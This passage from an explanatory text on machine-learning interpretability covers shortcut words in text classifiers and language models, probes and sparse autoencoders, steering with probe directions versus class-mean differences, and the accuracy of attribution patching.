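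"Titanic" has a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency of about zero for a film's sentiment, because swapping one title for another rarely changes the sentiment. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because deleting it can reverse a sentence's sentiment, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on what follows. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, so in practice the sorting depends mostly on the probability of necessity.

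They tested whether the distinction matters with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on pairs of sentences. They used two features. The first was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to some of the sentence pairs, which is irrelevant to the label. The second was the share of words that the two sentences have in common, which matters but doesn't determine the label on its own. After balancing the labels, they trained on pairs with a feature and tested on pairs without it, and vice versa. The exclamation marks made little difference, but a network trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few. Erasing the network's internal record of shared words also reduced its accuracy much more than erasing its record of the exclamation marks, which had little effect.

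This reply is convincing, and it shows that neither of Wang and Culotta's two categories suits "not". Deleting "not" as spurious would leave a classifier unable to tell "good" from "not good". Keeping it as genuine gives it one fixed coefficient, which is wrong whenever it precedes a word like "bad". Sorting single words can't solve this, because the model adds up each word's contribution separately.

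### Shortcut words in newer models

Wang and Culotta's matching does not run the classifier, so a neural network also needs a test of whether the model depends on the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this test for BERT and RoBERTa using MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The language model GPT-4o proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the second sentence. Merging duplicates and checking the code left 172. Statistical tests then narrowed these to ten, partly by *odds ratio*, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. GPT-4o next edited sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. A pattern counted as a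 shortcut if removing it lowered the network's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than three percentage points.

BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three that only BERT used all involved words such as "no" and "never". RoBERTa did not adopt these shortcuts, although it was trained on the same data, which contained the same associations.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It failed the test on both networks, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof that a model need not use a strongly associated pattern. The result is better described as inconclusive, because they had only 27 usable edits and the average drop was 7.4 points, larger than the 6.7 for one of the patterns that passed.

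None of the 13 sentiment patterns tested on film reviews passed. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so when a word like "superb" was removed, another expression of praise presumably took its place. An unchanged prediction therefore shows only that the particular word wasn't necessary, not that it has no effect on BERT's predictions.

For toxic comments, all ten patterns passed the test on both networks, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, which an auditor would want to know about. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", a word that Wang and Culotta's annotators had counted as genuine. The edits show that a network depends on a word, but a person still has to decide whether it should. A simpler ranking of single words by their association with the label had only insults in its top ten and missed the identity terms.

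In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for shortcuts in eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Unlike the planted shortcuts discussed earlier, these came from the habits of the people who wrote MNLI, who often made a contradiction by adding a word like "not". A logistic regression given only the words of the second sentence classifies 54% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with a third by guessing. The pairs it gets right are those a model could solve from such cues.

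The models may have seen MNLI during training, so the researchers built 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. Of these, 168 followed MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. They then deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

retention = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Every model did better on pairs in MNLI's style, where retention was 50% to 75%, than on pairs without the cues, where it was 37% to 57%. Among the MNLI-style pairs, those that the logistic regression had solved lost 11 to 28 points less than the others. A linear classifier can thus help find shortcuts in a far larger model, although here it identifies groups of examples, not single words. The comparison is imperfect because language models wrote the pairs, usually only one volunteer checked each, and the second sentences were longer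 in the pairs without cues.

When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the order reversed, and all seven models they tested this way stayed more accurate on the pairs without cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to the loss of cue words such as "not". But as Joshi and colleagues point out, "not" is also necessary to the meaning, so deleting it would hurt even a model that interprets every sentence correctly. Deleting the nouns is the cleaner test, though it too only shows what the models rely on when words are missing. On intact pairs without the cues, all eight models were right at least 93% of the time.

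## Coefficients and attributions inside language models

A language model's internal activations can also serve as features, and the same choice between coefficients and attribution scores applies to them. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). Researchers search these lists for concepts such as sentiment or truth, and want to know which concepts affect the text the model generates.

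### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs the language model on labelled reviews, records the activations at one layer and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label. The language model doesn't change. The probe's weights form a direction in the space of activations. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, training finds the direction that best separates the two classes, which may not be the direction from one class's average to the other's.

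Single activations are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list a, in which most entries are zero:

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The encoder (the upper line) computes the list, using a function σ that sets weak entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the list. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries active. Each entry is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and many are easy to describe. For example, one promotes words about hair.

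Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes trained without labels. Each feature has encoder weights, which detect it, and decoder weights, which show what it adds to the activations. The encoder weights may partly serve to cancel noise, as a suppressor's coefficient does, so Jørgensen and Hansen represent a feature by its decoder weights.

Researchers test a feature by intervening on it while the language model runs. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero, and *steering* adds a chosen amount to it, or adds a chosen direction to the activations. These tests are necessary because a probe's weights describe only the probe. If an early layer recorded whether a review is positive but no later layer used that record, a probe could still detect it perfectly. Erasing it would not change the model's output. RoBERTa's record of the exclamation marks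 in Joshi and colleagues' experiment was close to this.

### Scores and interventions in GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared both kinds of score with the effects of interventions. They ran GPT-2 Small on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder turned the layer-7 activations at each sentence's last token into 32,768 features. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty predicted the label from these features with 76.1% accuracy. They kept the 116 features that had non-zero coefficients and were active in at least 5% of sentences. A small neural network trained on those 116 features reached 73.5% accuracy.

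They then steered GPT-2 with each of the 116 features in turn and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects. "Size" compares absolute values, and "direction" takes the signs into account.

| Score | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Neural probe, size | Neural probe, direction |
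|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | no sign |
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times (input minus baseline) | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the linear probe, the weights tracked only the direction of the effects, while SHAP and its equivalents tracked only their size. Only the correlations of 0.410, 0.256, 0.278 and 0.279 stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

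How the scores are calculated probably explains much of this pattern. Each global SHAP score for the linear probe is a feature's weight multiplied by the difference between two sample averages. The sign of that difference is mostly chance, so the score's sign doesn't reliably match the weight's. The size of the difference tends to be larger for features that vary more. Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so strongly active features may have received both larger scores and stronger steering.

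SHAP scores for single sentences (local scores) matched the direction of ablation effects better than global scores did. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's local scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects, compared with −0.31 for its global scores. Since these features are zero most of the time, an active one is usually above its average, and its local score then has the same sign as its weight. Local scores were not better at predicting the size of the effects, and for the neural probe they were much worse, with a correlation of 0.08 compared with 0.37 for global scores.

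The researchers also tested the scores on edits with a known effect on sentiment. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one, then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. For insertions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.792 for SHAP and 0.610 for the probe weights. For deletions, every method was near chance (0.5), with local SHAP highest at 0.520.

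Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The position of the word could also explain the gap. The scores describe the last token, and an inserted sentiment word always comes just before the final full stop, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. When the researchers repeated the steering test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 80 tests for the linear probe or the 70 for the neural probe was significant after correction. The average correlations for the linear probe still had the same sign (0.320 for weights and direction, 0.264 for SHAP and size), and tests on 20 features can easily miss correlations this weak.

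A more basic limit is that the scores explain the probe, but the steering effects come from GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still correlate poorly with those effects if GPT-2 uses the features differently. The linear probe's weights give the exact effect of steering on the probe, so the low correlations are better evidence of a difference between the probe and GPT-2 than of a fault in SHAP.

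### Steering with probe weights or class means

A researcher who wants to change what a model writes could add the probe's weights to the activations. The main alternative is to add the difference between the two classes' average activations, which is also the activation pattern of a linear discriminant classifier.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why the two can differ. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that isn't at right angles to the first. If statements vary in the other feature, logistic regression cancels that variation by tilting its weights away from the truth direction, which improves classification. In the earlier suppressor example, the weights were (1, −1.01), but the class means differed only in x₁, so only about 70% of a push along those weights is along x₁.

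To test this, Marks and Tegmark fitted directions on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations. They then had Llama 2 models classify statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false, and added or subtracted each direction while the model processed the statement. An effect of 0 means the answers didn't change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse.

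| Model and training texts | False to true: probe | False to true: means | True to false: probe | True to false: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B, cities and negations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 13B, likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference worked much better than the other direction, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model the gap was smaller, and in one case the other direction worked better.

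Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave that statement the same probe score as the average true one. The larger the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference, the shorter the added vector. At 45 degrees, it is 71% as long as the mean difference.

The directions in the last row of the table came from text with likely or unlikely endings, which had nothing to do with truth, yet steering with the mean difference still changed many answers. True statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely, so successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

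*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods more broadly, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and choosing the steering strength separately for each method and concept. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A low rating on any of them lowered the combined score.

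| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Both scored far below prompting the model.

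The most careful comparison so far comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They studied a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the class means, S is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a discriminant that corrects for correlated activations, and a very large one gives d itself. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

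In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes separated the classes with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and some directions between them steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on new data. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on texts that matched the steering prompts. They computed their probes from the formula, so trained logistic regressions may behave somewhat differently.

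The mean difference doesn't always steer a model better than a probe direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that probe directions steered Llama 2 7B slightly better on all three of their tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe did slightly better for sentiment but much worse on questions where the prompt conflicted with the model's knowledge. It succeeded on 42% of those questions, compared with 60% for the mean difference and 41% without steering.

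Sometimes the choice of direction hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 (1 means identical) for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model. The similarity was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The mean difference is the safer default for steering, but a developer can compare the two directions first and test both if they differ.

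### Choosing autoencoder features

Researchers who steer with sparse autoencoder features have to choose among thousands of them, and usually rank them by how strongly each responds to the concept. AxBench shows that this can fail to improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

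Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce particular words. Few features do both. In the Gemma 2 models, input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

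Their *output score* measures this directly. They amplify a feature in a single run on a neutral prompt and record how probable its associated words become. This test was a better guide to choosing features than ranking them by detection. Dropping features with low output scores raised the AxBench steering score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

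Jørgensen and Hansen combined an output-score filter with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their method came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, but prompting still did better. The comparison favours their method because they tested concepts for which their search had found a good feature, rather than a fixed list.

Even when a ranking is useful, its top k features may not form the best set. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features, drew another 50 at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100. One reason is that an autoencoder often splits a concept into several similar features, some of which rank low even though they steer well. Adding features similar to those already in the set raised success rates by up to 4.5 percentage points.

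### Attribution patching

Researchers also want to know which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. These parts include single neurons and *attention heads*, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own weights over the tokens. *Activation patching* measures a part's effect by intervention. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then repeats the first run with one part's activation copied from the second. If M is the model's score for the correct answer, a is the original activation and δ is the change, the effect is

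Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Every part needs its own run, and a large model can have billions of them. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

Δ ≈ ∂M/∂a · δ

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every part of the model on a pair of prompts. Zhang and colleagues' survey of attribution methods groups this method with plain gradients and gradient times input, based on technique. Apart from the sign, the method is gradient times (input minus baseline), where the second prompt is the baseline.

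It also has the weaknesses of gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how saturation makes the estimate too small and how a variant based on Integrated Gradients addresses this. The estimate can also be too large. In an early check on connections between parts of a model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

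In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the change, δ. Curvature at the patched part was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network. They therefore add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M. For M = a², with a = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 3. The gradient gives 2, and the second-order term adds the missing 1. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one.

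The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to in the names task, and complete a factual statement in the facts task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
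| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the uncorrected error ranged from 7% to 69%. Corrected estimates nearly matched the real interventions in some cases, but the correction hardly helped with facts. In Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error. Errors this large can make an important part of a model rank too low. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

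Another remedy is to run a few real interventions and use the errors they reveal to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many estimates for the same prompt are wrong in the same direction. They measured a sample of parts exactly, shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error and used their remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using all the measurements to check the largest estimates. A part's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion.

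Accurate estimates from attribution patching on one model don't guarantee accurate estimates on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects in models that control robots from images and written instructions. For one of them, π₀.₅, the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. For changes to directions in the instructions, the estimated effect was large and positive, but the real effect was negative. Anyone using the method on a new model therefore needs to check a sample of its estimates against real patches.

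Exact patching changes one part at a time, so it has the same limitation as occlusion. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer, the researcher has to patch both together to find out that the model needs at least one of them.
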